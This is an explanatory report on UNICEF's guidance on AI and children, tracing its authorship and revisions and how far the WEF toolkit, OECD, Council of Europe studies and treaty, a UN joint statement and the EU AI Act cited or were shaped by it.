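# How UNICEF's guidance on AI for children, led by Steven Vosloo, has been used and criticised

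## What does UNICEF's guidance ask for, and who wrote it?

UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, publishes guidance on how governments and companies should consider children when they write policies on artificial intelligence (AI) or build AI systems. The first of three versions, *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020), was a draft for comment and trial. UNICEF released version 2.0 at an online conference it held with the Finnish government on 30 November and 1 December 2021, according to UNICEF's *Global Forum on AI for Children*. Version 3.0, renamed *Guidance on AI and children*, came out in December 2025.

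None of the three creates a legal duty, so a government breaks no law by ignoring the guidance, and a parent cannot sue a company for failing to follow it. Any effect the guidance has had must have come through people who chose to use it, such as officials drafting strategies, legislators and product teams.

### The gap UNICEF saw

The project began in 2019, when governments were publishing national AI strategies. Steven Vosloo, the UNICEF policy specialist who led it, recalled that the starting question was whether these strategies, and the ethical guidelines appearing alongside them, recognised children at all. His account is in *AI & Child Rights* (2023), the transcript of a session at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy.

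Most national AI strategies said little about children. Penagos (2020), in *What do national AI strategies say about children?*, reported on UNICEF's review of 20 strategies (the draft guidance puts the number at 19). UNICEF searched each one for four topics: better services and quality of life for children, protection of their data and privacy, teaching them AI skills, and preparing them as a workforce. One strategy had no meaningful mention of children, and barely a handful spent more than 1,000 words on these topics. The strategies usually mentioned children as pupils or future workers, and generally left out their freedom of expression and their protection from discrimination, abuse and exploitation.

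Word counts measure attention only roughly. UNICEF's *National AI strategies and children* (2020), the policy brief behind the review, does not compare countries with one another because their strategies differed so much in length and maturity. It also covers only AI strategies, and a country that left children out of its strategy could still protect them through data protection or consumer law. The finding is therefore only that the people who planned for AI in those years rarely thought about children except as a future labour force.

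More than 160 sets of AI principles already existed by 2020, and UNICEF said it did not want its draft guidance to add another. It accepted that the usual principles, such as privacy and fairness, hold for children too, but argued that they need to be applied differently because a child understands less of what an AI system does, has fewer ways to object, and often cannot get a mistake in their data corrected. A child also lives with the result for longer. Vosloo made that point in a November 2021 interview, UN News' *Digital Child's Play*, saying that software that sorts a child into a category early on may limit what education the child can get years later.

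### Authors, money and advisers

The acknowledgements in the 2020 draft list four authors: Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden, Klara Pigmans of the organisation ALLAI, and Vosloo and Melanie Penagos of UNICEF. Laurence Chandy, who directed UNICEF's internal think-tank, and Jasmina Byrne, who headed its policy unit, oversaw the work. Finland's foreign ministry supplied money and technical support.

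The author notes to Vosloo and Penagos (2021), in *Growing Up In An AI World*, list Vosloo as project lead and Penagos as project manager. The moderator of the 2023 session introduced Vosloo as "the person behind" the guidance. He did drive the project, but the description is too generous if it means he wrote the text, since half of the draft's authors came from outside UNICEF. The draft also carries a disclaimer that its statements are its authors' views and do not necessarily reflect UNICEF's policies.

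UNICEF held five regional workshops on the guidance with more than 200 participants from 39 countries, and collected 33 survey responses from experts who could not attend. It also consulted almost 250 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. After UNICEF published the draft, 50 organisations and individuals sent comments, and eight public and private bodies tried it in their own work.

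In the 2021 interview, Vosloo said the guidance was intended for governments and the private sector, and he hoped its recommendations would "filter down to the people who are actually writing the code". He also wanted commitment from top management and senior ministers. Decisions about AI often set profit against ethics, he said, and a programmer cannot settle that conflict alone.

By August 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, Vosloo was less sure that the existing guidance was enough. In *How will generative AI affect children?*, Vosloo (2023) wrote that resources such as UNICEF's nine requirements still gave plenty of direction, but that policymakers would have to reinterpret existing policies for new settings and might need new guidance and regulation. At the Internet Governance Forum that year, he added that principles for responsible AI are fairly easy to arrive at but much harder to apply,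 because they come into tension with each other.

The most recent biography of Vosloo, an undated Family Online Safety Institute page titled *Steven Vosloo*, still lists him as UNICEF staff, with the title Digital Foresight and Policy Specialist at the Office of Strategy and Evidence – Innocenti. UNICEF's web page for version 3.0 of the guidance credits an expert advisory group, a consultation and peer reviewers, but names no author. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) warned about AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, five months before version 3.0 covered them. This makes it likely that Vosloo had some involvement in version 3.0, but doesn't establish that he wrote it.

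The advisers matter for a different reason. Several of them came from organisations that later used the guidance or passed judgement on it. UNICEF's *AI for children*, the project's main page, and the draft's acknowledgements between them show the following people on the first advisory board:

- Kay Firth-Butterfield, Seth Bergeson and Eddan Katz, of the World Economic Forum, the foundation behind the Davos meetings
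- Maria Luciana Axente, of the British arm of the consultancy PwC
- John C. Havens, Alpesh Shah and Konstantinos Karachalios, of the IEEE Standards Association, which writes technical standards for engineers
- Baroness Beeban Kidron, founder of the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online

People from these organisations helped to shape the guidance, so a citation by one of the organisations is weaker evidence of influence than a citation by a body with no prior connection. Such citations are not improper, and UNICEF names them all openly as contributors. The advisory group on the project page today overlaps only in part. It includes Axente (now representing the trade association techUK), Dignum (the former co-author), a different IEEE representative and a policy director from Microsoft, but nobody from the World Economic Forum or 5Rights.

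### From nine requirements to ten

UNICEF bases its guidance on three aims drawn from the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. AI policies and systems should protect children, provide fairly for their needs, and let them take part in decisions about AI. UNICEF turns these aims into requirements, each with its own recommendations. Version 2.0 kept the draft's nine requirements, while version 3.0 has ten, in a different order. The table lists the version 3.0 requirements in order, each beside its closest counterpart from 2021, with the wording slightly shortened.

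| Version 3.0 (2025) | Closest match in version 2.0 (2021) |
|---|---|
| 1. Regulatory frameworks, oversight and compliance | No separate requirement |
| 2. Safety | 5. Safety |
| 3. Data and privacy | 4. Data and privacy |
| 4. Non-discrimination and fairness | 3. Fairness and non-discrimination |
| 5. Transparency, explainability and accountability | 6. Transparency, explainability and accountability |
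| 6. Respect for human and child rights through responsible AI practice | 7. Knowledge of AI and children's rights for governments and businesses |
| 7. Best interests, development and well-being | 1. Development and well-being |
| 8. Inclusion of and for children | 2. Inclusion of and for children |
| 9. Preparing and skilling children for developments in AI | 8. Preparing children for developments in AI |
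| 10. An enabling environment | 9. An enabling environment |

Regulation is the only wholly new heading in the 2025 version, and it now comes first, but some of its advice was already in the 2020 draft. Under transparency, then the sixth requirement, the draft told governments to revise their laws and set up oversight bodies. Safety has moved from fifth to second, and well-being from first to seventh. The numbers are not a formal ranking, though the new order puts rules and protection ahead of the benefits of AI. The wording of what is now the sixth requirement is also stronger. It calls for governments and businesses to respect children's rights, whereas the 2020 draft called for giving them knowledge of those rights.

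Most of the new material is in the requirements. UNICEF lists AI companions; AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent; the AI supply chain, including child labour and training data that contains illegal content; environmental effects; and AI in armed conflict and cyber operations. Under safety, the 2020 draft recommended using AI to detect child sexual abuse images, and by 2025 UNICEF was also addressing the use of AI to produce them. The environment was less new as a topic, since the draft had already said, with little emphasis, that AI systems should not harm the physical environment. In June 2026, UNICEF followed up on companions with *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), a policy brief that compares how six jurisdictions regulate them.

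### What transparency means for a ministry and for a company

"Transparency" can mean many things, so the 2020 draft explains its transparency requirement in some detail. It does not always separate the duties of governments from those of companies, but most seem to belong to one or the other.

UNICEF's guidance says a company that makes a talking toy or a chatbot should tell children plainly that they are not talking to a human. The company should explain how the product works and what happens to the child's data, in language that suits the child's age, with animations if they help. Parents should be able to learn what the product is for and why the company made it, since they are the ones who consent. The guidance also says the product should protect children whether or not they understand it, so a company could not defend a manipulative design by pointing to a clear notice on the first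 screen.

Under UNICEF's guidance, a government that uses AI to help decide welfare claims or school applications should have a person make the final decision and make sure the family knows that AI played a part. As a regulator, it should include children's rights in its AI rules and create an oversight body that hears appeals, provides timely redress and involves child rights experts in its audits.

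These are substantial demands, but the draft contains little to measure them by. It sets no deadline for redress and doesn't specify who decides whether an explanation suits a nine-year-old. The authors say the text has to stay general to work in different countries, and UNICEF supplied a roadmap for policymakers and a planning sheet for software teams to fill in the detail. But because the text is general, almost any company could claim to meet the requirement, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

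Other requirements are in tension with each other, as Vosloo said. The draft asks developers to include data from children of many regions, ages and backgrounds for the sake of fairness, because a medical system trained on adults may give a child the wrong treatment. It also asks them to protect privacy by collecting as little data about children as possible. The draft acknowledges this tension and calls for "proportional" use of data, which leaves developers to decide how to balance the two.

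One way to work through such conflicts is a child rights impact assessment. This is a structured check, ideally done before release, of how a policy or product would affect each of children's rights. Under safety, the draft recommends that national AI policies call for these assessments even when a public body is only considering buying a system.

### Treaty, interpretation, advice

UNICEF's guidance is only advice, although its language of rights can make it sound binding. The Convention on the Rights of the Child binds the states that have ratified it, and allAfrica's *New Coalition Puts Children's Rights At the Centre of the AI Age* (2026) notes that it is the most widely ratified human rights treaty in the world. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, issued General Comment No. 25, which explains how the Convention applies to the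 digital environment, including AI. A general comment is not binding, but it carries authority because the same committee examines how well states keep to the treaty. UNICEF's guidance carries less authority because UNICEF does not judge whether states comply.

Article 12 of the Convention gives children the right to express their views on matters that affect them, and states that have ratified the treaty must respect that right. The draft guidance cites the article when it "strongly" recommends that children take part in designing AI systems that they will use or that will affect them. Software companies are not parties to the Convention, so for them this is only a recommendation unless a state writes it into law.

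The guidance is voluntary, so it matters what people mean when they say that someone has "used" it. There are three degrees of use: citation, where a document names the guidance; adoption, where a government or company commits to it; and implementation, where practice changes because of it.

An invented example shows the difference between citing, adopting and implementing the guidance. An education ministry cites UNICEF's guidance by listing it in a footnote to a plan for AI in schools. A year later it adopts the guidance when the minister announces that the ministry will follow all nine requirements of version 2.0, though nothing has yet changed in any classroom. The ministry then refuses to buy a tutoring program until the supplier makes it tell pupils that they are talking to a machine. If officials made that demand because of the guidance, they implemented it. If the supplier had planned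 the notice anyway, or a consumer law already required it, pupils would see the same notice, but the guidance would not be the reason for it.

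## How did the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the Council of Europe use it?

The World Economic Forum, the OECD (a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries) and the Council of Europe (a 46-member human rights organisation, separate from the EU) have each cited UNICEF's guidance in at least one document, but none of them commits itself to following the guidance in these documents. The Forum's toolkit for companies covers many of the same topics as the guidance, while the OECD used it as one reference among dozens. The Council of Europe described the guidance in a study of national laws but did not mention it in the article on children in its AI treaty.

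### The World Economic Forum's toolkit

The World Economic Forum (2022) launched its toolkit on 29 March 2022, four months after UNICEF released version 2.0. It is for companies that make AI products for children, such as smart toys, and contains guidelines for product teams, a checklist for executives, a proposed label and a guide for parents.

The product guidelines in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* (2022) have five principles: fair, inclusive, responsible, safe and transparent (FIRST). The Forum's introduction to them does not mention UNICEF, but each principle is fairly close to one of the nine requirements that UNICEF set out in 2021.

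| Forum principle | What the Forum wants from product teams | Closest requirement in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Avoid harm, and watch for bias and exclusion | 3. Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Inclusive | Give children a sense of belonging, and make products usable for children with disabilities or from other language groups | 2. Inclusion of and for children |
| Responsible | Recognise gaps in the team's own expertise, and test whether a product suits a child's age and stage of development | 1. Development and well-being; part of 7. Knowledge of AI and children's rights |
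| Safe | Share responsibility with parents for protecting children from manipulation, strangers and their own impulses | 5. Safety |
| Transparent | Give the disclaimers that the law requires, and label the product | 6. Transparency, explainability and accountability |

Privacy is the most important omission. UNICEF made it a separate requirement, but the Forum has no privacy principle. The Forum deals with privacy partly through the label, which should tell families about their options for increasing it. That moves some of the work from the company to the parent, who has to read the label and change the settings.

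The Forum's principles also have no match for UNICEF's last two requirements, preparing children for AI and creating an enabling environment, or for the part of the seventh that concerns governments. These omissions are less surprising, since a toy company does not write school curricula or national policy, and the Forum put some advice for families in its separate guide. The Forum also treated inclusion more narrowly. UNICEF wanted children to take part in designing AI systems, whereas the Forum's inclusive principle is mainly about whether a child can use the finished product and feels welcome doing so. The Forum did say that young people were on the team that produced the toolkit.

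The World Economic Forum's label goes further than UNICEF's guidance. The Forum compares it to the nutritional information on food packaging. A company would print it on the box and also put it online, accessible by QR code. It would explain how the AI works and what options the user has. The Forum also recommends including details such as a suggested age and whether the product uses a camera or microphone. Companies don't have to use the label, but an outsider can easily check whether a box carries it, which is much harder to do for UNICEF's request for child-friendly explanations.

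The World Economic Forum's toolkit explicitly refers to UNICEF in its checklist for executives, which has five steps: know the legal duties, build a diverse team, train it, help regulators write rules, and support product labels. The first step, headed "Know the legal duties and regulatory constraints", tells executives to use existing guidance and names three examples: UNICEF's guidance, the IEEE's code of ethics and the Forum's own guidance. The heading gives UNICEF's guidance a legal weight it does not have, because none of the three is law. An executive could follow them all and still break data protection law, or ignore them all without necessarily breaking any law.

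The same step asks companies to set up internal oversight, add external oversight if they can, and report publicly on what they do. This covers part of what UNICEF meant by accountability, but the checklist does not mention appeals or redress.

UNICEF and the Forum had worked together from the start, so the resemblance between the two documents is not good evidence that UNICEF influenced the Forum. UNICEF's *Generation AI*, a web page about an earlier initiative, lists the Forum as a partner, and in 2018 the two organisations published a joint paper on the opportunities and risks of AI for children. In an early note on the planned guidance, UNICEF (2019) wrote that it had started working with the Forum, the University of California, Berkeley, and others. On an undated event page, UNICEF said it was developing the guidance "in collaboration with" the Forum and other organisations.

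Some of the same people were also involved in both UNICEF's guidance and the Forum's toolkit. Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Forum's head of AI, spoke for the toolkit at its launch and had been one of UNICEF's advisers. PwC, which also had an adviser on UNICEF's board, said it had worked with the Forum to develop the toolkit. Seth Bergeson, who also represented the Forum on that board, was both a Forum fellow and a PwC manager by May 2022, according to Children and Screens' *On how companies can design AI for kids* (2022).

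The FIRST principles may have come from UNICEF's requirements, or both may have come from conversations that began in 2018. The second explanation seems at least as likely. If it is right, the toolkit would reflect shared authorship as much as UNICEF's influence.

### The OECD's documents

The OECD's main statement on children online, the *Recommendation of the Council on Children in the Digital Environment* (2021), does not cite the guidance. It sets out principles for governments and comes with guidelines for companies that provide digital services. Its preamble names the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the Council of Europe's 2018 guidelines on children in the digital environment and the OECD's own recommendation on AI, then refers only in general terms to important work in other international forums.

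Timing probably explains part of why the OECD didn't cite UNICEF's guidance. The OECD adopted its text on 31 May 2021, after about four years of preparation and six months before version 2.0 of the guidance came out. It could have cited the 2020 draft, but the OECD text's preamble mostly lists formal instruments.

Parts of the OECD's guidelines nevertheless resemble UNICEF's. The OECD wants companies to give children information in plain, age-appropriate language and to limit the personal data they collect. It also says companies should not profile children or make automated decisions about them without a compelling reason and safeguards. Both organisations worked from the same Convention, so these similarities don't show that one copied the other.

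An OECD recommendation is not legally binding either, but it carries a political commitment, and governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to implement it. The OECD planned to report to its Council in 2026 on how the recommendation had been implemented. UNICEF's guidance has no adhering governments and no comparable review.

In May 2022 the OECD published a companion document to help governments carry out the recommendation. The topics listed in its abstract include children's privacy, digital literacy and child safety by design, but not AI.

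The first clear citations came in 2025. The OECD's *Enhancing child well-being in the digital age*, a chapter in a longer report on children's digital lives, cites version 2.0 four times as "Dignum et al., 2021". AI was a side issue in the report. In announcing it, the OECD (2025) stressed cyberbullying, problematic social media use and the time that screens take from reading, exercise and friends.

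One of the four citations fits UNICEF's text well. The OECD argues that developers can reduce bias by using data that reflects the needs of different cultures and regions, as UNICEF had recommended. The OECD also cites UNICEF's report on what adolescents think about AI at this point.

The other three are harder to explain. One supports a list of ways generative AI can help detect disinformation, although UNICEF released version 2.0 a year before ChatGPT appeared. The remaining two are about virtual reality, where the OECD recommends age-appropriate content controls and "safe zones" in which children can report abuse. None of UNICEF's nine requirements is specifically about virtual reality. The guidance may broadly support these passages, since it asks for products that are safe and suit a child's age, but the OECD probably did not get the specific measures from it.

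There was also influence in the other direction, since UNICEF took the definition of AI in its 2020 draft from the OECD.

### The Council of Europe's survey of governments

The Council of Europe's main document on this subject is *Mapping Study on the rights of the child and artificial intelligence* (Aitken, Mahomed and colleagues, 2024), which examines how member states protect children's rights in relation to AI. It combined a review of existing frameworks with an online survey of governments. The survey had 53 questions in five parts, and an opening question directed each government to the parts that applied to it. The Council's committee on children's rights sent out the survey in July 2023 with an October deadline, and 16 of the 46 member states replied.

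Seven of the sixteen countries (Albania, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Iceland and Slovenia) said they had neither a law nor non-binding guidelines on AI and children. Five (Armenia, Belgium, Finland, Switzerland and Türkiye) had no law but recommended some guidance. Only Portugal reported having such a law. The study does not place Hungary, Latvia or Norway in any of these groups, though Latvia and Norway said their existing laws were enough.

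The only law in the survey is Portugal's charter on human rights in the digital era. One article covers AI, and another gives children a right to special protection online. The government told the researchers that the charter refers to the Convention on the Rights of the Child and General Comment No. 25. Parliament passed the charter in May 2021, before version 2.0 of UNICEF's guidance existed, so it was not based on the finished guidance.

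Aitken and colleagues mention UNICEF's guidance in two places. In the review, they devote a paragraph to version 2.0, which they describe as a comprehensive framework that stresses inclusion, fairness, privacy and explainability. In the survey results, they use Finland as an example of a state with non-binding guidance, because Finland reported that it had helped to develop and try out UNICEF's guidance. They report no other government mentioning UNICEF's document.

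Finland is a weak example of influence. Its government had the closest ties to the project, and its foreign ministry had helped to pay for the guidance, so its officials could be expected to know about it. In another part of the study, Aitken and colleagues list Finland and France as the two countries that, by 2023, reported no mention of children in their national AI strategies. This gap had led UNICEF to start the project. Finland's two answers can both be true, since a government can take part in a trial without rewriting its strategy, and the strategy may be older than the guidance.

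The survey is limited as evidence about the guidance because almost two-thirds of member states did not reply, and those that did were describing themselves. Some of the results also conflict. Aitken and colleagues count Iceland among the countries whose AI strategy considers children implicitly, for example as a vulnerable group, but two paragraphs later they write that Iceland's strategy does not refer to children explicitly or implicitly.

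The survey also does not show how many governments knew about UNICEF's document. Of the governments that answered the question on international standards, 77% cited the Convention and 69% cited General Comment No. 25. UNICEF's guidance does not appear in the results, which include only treaties, a court's case law and texts from the UN committee or the Council of Europe itself. If governments were choosing from a set list, the guidance may not have been on it.

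Most governments that were asked why they had no law on AI and children said they had not yet considered the subject in enough depth. Others did not know where to begin, or lacked time and resources. Most gave similar reasons for not having written non-binding guidelines. UNICEF had published its guidance, with a roadmap for policymakers, for governments in this position almost two years earlier. Many governments were instead waiting for the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty. Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, also intended to follow the AI Act. This suggests that officials paid more attention to forthcoming binding law than to UNICEF's existing advice.

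The study's recommendations are close to UNICEF's. Aitken and colleagues call for child rights impact assessments, for children to take part in drafting laws, and for public authorities and companies to bear the main responsibility. They do not credit UNICEF with these ideas, and they refer to the Council of Europe committee's terms of reference when discussing impact assessments.

The authors were also connected to the guidance through their employer, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It had been one of UNICEF's pilot partners, as they state in the study. The institute's *AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing* (2023) lists both UNICEF and the Council of Europe among the organisations that the institute's children's rights team works with. The researchers were well placed to judge the guidance, but they would have known about it whether or not it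 had much influence elsewhere.

Two other frameworks in the review, the Forum's toolkit and an IEEE standard for age-appropriate digital services, have similar connections. The IEEE standard is based on principles from the 5Rights Foundation. The Forum, the IEEE and 5Rights had all advised UNICEF, so the review is partly a list of documents by organisations that already worked together.

### The AI treaty

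On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first international treaty on AI, and opened it for signature that September. Unlike the documents discussed so far, the treaty binds the states that become parties to it. The EU signed on 5 September 2024 but, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265* (2025), still had to conclude the treaty.

Article 18 requires each party to take due account of the specific needs and vulnerabilities of children and of people with disabilities. It mentions neither UNICEF's guidance nor General Comment No. 25. But *AI Treaty recognises child rights, fails on corporate oversight* (2024), by 5Rights Foundation, which observed the drafting, says that the treaty recognises children's rights under the Convention on the Rights of the Child as the General Comment explains them. The treaty's explanatory report can help readers understand the article,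 but the Council of Europe (2024) says that the report is not an authoritative interpretation.

The founder of 5Rights had advised UNICEF on the guidance, so people familiar with it were close to the negotiations. 5Rights credits the Convention and the General Comment but does not mention the guidance, which is unsurprising because the guidance has lower standing than either.

5Rights sees limited reach over companies as the treaty's main weakness. A state that joins must apply all the obligations to its public sector but can decide whether to apply them in full to private companies. If a welfare office uses AI to decide which families a social worker should visit, the obligations cover that system, including the duty to consider children's needs. If a company in the same country sells a chatbot to teenagers, they may not cover it unless the government has chosen to extend them. Stoyanova,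 in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the way the treaty covers public authorities and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

5Rights and other campaign groups called on governments to declare that they would apply the treaty fully to companies. Without such declarations, the treaty's main weakness could be its limited power over companies, which is also the main weakness of UNICEF's guidance.

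### The United Nations joint statement

In November 2025 a group of UN bodies and partner organisations issued the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The statement urges governments, companies and international organisations to respect children's rights when they build and govern AI, and it cites version 2.0 of UNICEF's guidance twice.

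Both citations are in endnotes, and neither supports a recommendation. The first lists the guidance among about twenty relevant documents, including labour conventions and General Assembly resolutions. The second supports a general remark that AI and other technologies are changing the world for present and future generations of children. The signatories relied on other texts for their recommendations. For transparency and accountability, for example, they cite the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and for teaching about AI in schools, they cite UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. For child rights impact assessments, they cite a separate UNICEF toolbox from 2025.

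UNICEF was also a signatory, so it was partly citing itself. ITU staff had also commented on the 2020 draft. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's signature adds the most weight. By signing, the committee accepted the guidance as a relevant document, but not as an interpretation of what the Convention requires.

The statement's content is closer to version 3.0, which UNICEF published a month later, than to the version it cites. The signatories want safeguards against children becoming unhealthily attached to AI that imitates human interaction. They also cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the environmental costs of AI and its military use, all of which UNICEF lists among the new material in version 3.0. They say that companies "shall" carry out regular audits and child rights impact assessments, although the statement creates no legal duty to do so. Because the two texts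 appeared so close together, it is hard to tell whether UNICEF brought these topics to the joint statement from its own revision or took some of them from the other signatories.

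## Did it shape how the EU AI Act treats children?

UNICEF's guidance probably had little effect on the EU AI Act. The Act's main provisions on children were already in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, seven months before version 2.0 of the guidance came out, so only the 2020 draft could have influenced them. The Commission knew about that draft, having cited it in a strategy on children's rights in March 2021. But the Act names the Convention on the Rights of the Child and General Comment No. 25, not UNICEF's guidance, and those two texts explain its wording at least as well.

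### What the Act says about children

The EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans a short list of practices and puts strict duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Most other AI systems face only some transparency rules, and general-purpose models have their own rules. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

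One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose without creating duties, refers to children's rights under the Convention and General Comment No. 25. Article 5 bans AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list and requires it to consider age, among other factors, when judging how vulnerable the affected people are. Article 9 requires companies that make high-risk systems to consider possible harm to under-18s when they manage risks.

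Children also benefit from provisions that do not single them out. The high-risk list includes AI that decides who gets a school place, marks pupils' work or monitors exams for cheating. Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A company may not release a system meant for this purpose. It also may not release one that lacks reasonable safeguards if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification. A separate new ban covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people, of any age, made without their consent.

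The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table compares the provisions on children with the Commission's 2021 proposal.

| Provision | 2021 proposal | Current text | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital on children's rights | Cites the Convention and General Comment No. 25 | Same references | Creates no duty |
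| Article 5: exploiting vulnerability due to age | Banned if meant to distort behaviour and likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Distorting behaviour in effect is enough, but the harm must be significant | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 7: adding high-risk uses | Age counts as a source of vulnerability | Unchanged on age | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9: risk management | "Specific consideration" of whether children are likely to use the system or be affected by it | Consideration of whether it is likely to harm under-18s | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as school admissions; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys |
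| Article 5: AI that generates child sexual abuse material | None | Banned, with conditions | 2 December 2026 |

Some systems will have even longer to comply. A school admissions system put on the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk duties only if its maker significantly changes the design, though a system meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

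### Who asked for the changes

The 2026 ban was the only new provision in this table. Parliament and the governments of the member states did not introduce the others but changed their wording, sometimes in children's favour and sometimes not.

The best-documented requests during the negotiations came from the 5Rights Foundation and its allies. In *AI Act* (2021), its response to the Commission's proposal, 5Rights welcomed the ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities but said the text gave no means of enforcing it. It also wanted the EU to treat every AI system that children were likely to use or be affected by as high-risk. In a joint letter with other organisations, it asked for a child rights impact assessment of all such systems.

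The coalition included Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, and groups for parents and mental health professionals. By April 2023 it represented more than 2,000 organisations, according to Agence Europe's *Ahead of Parliament’s committee vote, NGO coalition calls on MEPs*. It wanted a ban on any system that could foreseeably exploit children's vulnerabilities, and a requirement for companies to prove that they complied, as 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter to the EU* explains.

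The final Article 5 is closer to what the coalition wanted than the 2021 wording was, because it covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whatever the company intended. Campaigners had at one stage feared losing the ban altogether. In *European Parliament’s revisions of AI Act risk jeopardising child safety*, 5Rights Foundation accused Parliament of dropping the Commission's specific protection for children.

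The Act also requires national authorities to pay particular attention to systems that put vulnerable groups at risk. This requirement was not in the 2021 proposal. In March 2023, 5Rights Foundation (2023) and its allies backed amendments to the article that now contains it, so they may have helped bring about this change.

The Act does not meet the campaigners' two largest demands. It does not treat all AI that affects children as high-risk, and it does not require a child rights impact assessment. It does require a broader fundamental rights impact assessment, which was added after the 2021 proposal. This applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk systems. They must say which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. A school would therefore have to consider its pupils, but it would not have to go through each of children's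 rights as UNICEF recommends.

These campaigners do not seem to have relied much on UNICEF's guidance, despite the ties between 5Rights and UNICEF. In their March 2023 letter, they cited the recital on General Comment No. 25 and the Commission's wording of Article 9. After the Act passed, the director of 5Rights said the Convention and the General Comment should guide how the EU implements the Act, according to 5Rights Foundation's *AI Act has potential to transform children’s online experience*.

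The 2026 ban has a similar history. In a February 2026 letter, Eurochild (2026) and other organisations asked for a change to Article 5 in line with a global call to ban "nudifying" tools, which turn ordinary photos into nude images. 5Rights later said its coalition had helped to secure the ban. UNICEF had expanded its guidance to cover AI-generated abuse material two months before the letter, which may have increased the pressure, but the organisations based their request on the global call.

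### Possible routes from UNICEF to the Act

The strongest link is in the European Commission's *EU Strategy on the Rights of the Child*, from March 2021. In the section on the digital world, the Commission wrote that AI "has and will have a great impact on children and their rights", and cited UNICEF's 2020 draft guidance in an endnote. Two sentences later, it announced that its upcoming AI law would identify high-risk systems that threaten fundamental rights, including those of children.

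The citation shows that people in the Commission knew about the draft while others there were finishing the AI proposal. But the Commission cited the draft only for the general point that AI affects children. It did not mention any of UNICEF's nine requirements, and none of the actions it promised in that section was specifically about regulating AI. It also cited General Comment No. 25, then only weeks old, and a month later the AI proposal referred to the General Comment rather than UNICEF's draft.

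Virginia Dignum, one of the draft's four authors, is another possible link. She was a member of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people from universities, industry and civil society. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy, transparency and fairness, and the Act refers to them in its recitals. The group therefore influenced the Act, but it finished its work in July 2020, two months before UNICEF published its draft. Dignum is more likely to have brought ideas from the EU group to UNICEF than the other way round.

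Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, gave a keynote on future trends in AI policy at UNICEF's forum in late 2021. She called the work on children urgent. "If we wait for them to grow up, then the damage is already done," UNICEF quotes her as saying. The proposed AI Act was then seven months old, and Parliament could still amend it. Her speech shows that she had contact with the project, but not that she used the guidance in the negotiations.

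Parliament also had a lead negotiator with an interest in children's rights. Digital Watch's *WS #172 Regulating AI and Emerging Risks for Children’s Rights* lists Brando Benifei as co-chair of Parliament's group on child rights and as co-rapporteur of the AI Act, which means he jointly steered it through Parliament. He appeared in that session with Baroness Kidron, the founder of 5Rights. This is also evidence only of contact, and more with 5Rights than with UNICEF.

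The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had been one of UNICEF's pilot partners and studied the guidance most closely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, Charisi, Chaudron and colleagues (2022) reviewed existing policies and the research on three kinds of AI: recommender systems, conversational agents and robots. They also held two workshops with children and young people and three with researchers and policymakers. They gave UNICEF's project its own section, which lists all nine requirements of version 2.0.

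The report by Charisi and colleagues came out a year after the proposal, so it could have influenced only the negotiations. It carries a disclaimer that it does not imply a policy position of the Commission. They compared their main findings with the expert group's seven requirements rather than UNICEF's nine. They quoted the Commission's draft of Article 9 as an example of how the proposed law already considered children. There is no sign that the negotiators used their report.

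One of their workshop findings suggests that UNICEF's priorities had not fully reached officials. Researchers and children thought it important for AI to be transparent and explainable, but policymakers gave this the lowest priority of all the topics. The workshops were small, so this is weak evidence about EU officials in general.

### A closer look at Article 9

Article 9 is a good test of UNICEF's influence because it places specific duties on companies. The provider of a high-risk system must identify risks, reduce them and keep reviewing them for as long as the system is in use. The 2021 proposal, which Charisi and colleagues quote, required the provider to consider whether the system was "likely to be accessed by or have an impact on children".

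The child rights impact assessment is the part of UNICEF's 2020 draft that most closely matches the AI Act's requirement. Both would make someone think about children before a system causes harm, but UNICEF's assessment is much more demanding and is not limited to high-risk systems.

General Comment No. 25 is an equally plausible source of the idea. It asks governments to require companies to carry out child rights impact assessments and publish them.

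The Commission may instead have taken the phrase "likely to be accessed by" from Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code or the wider debate about it. The code, a set of data protection rules that came into force in September 2020, applies to online services that children are likely to access. Digital Watch describes Baroness Kidron as its architect. UNICEF's draft may still have made officials more receptive to the idea, but Article 9 can be explained without it.

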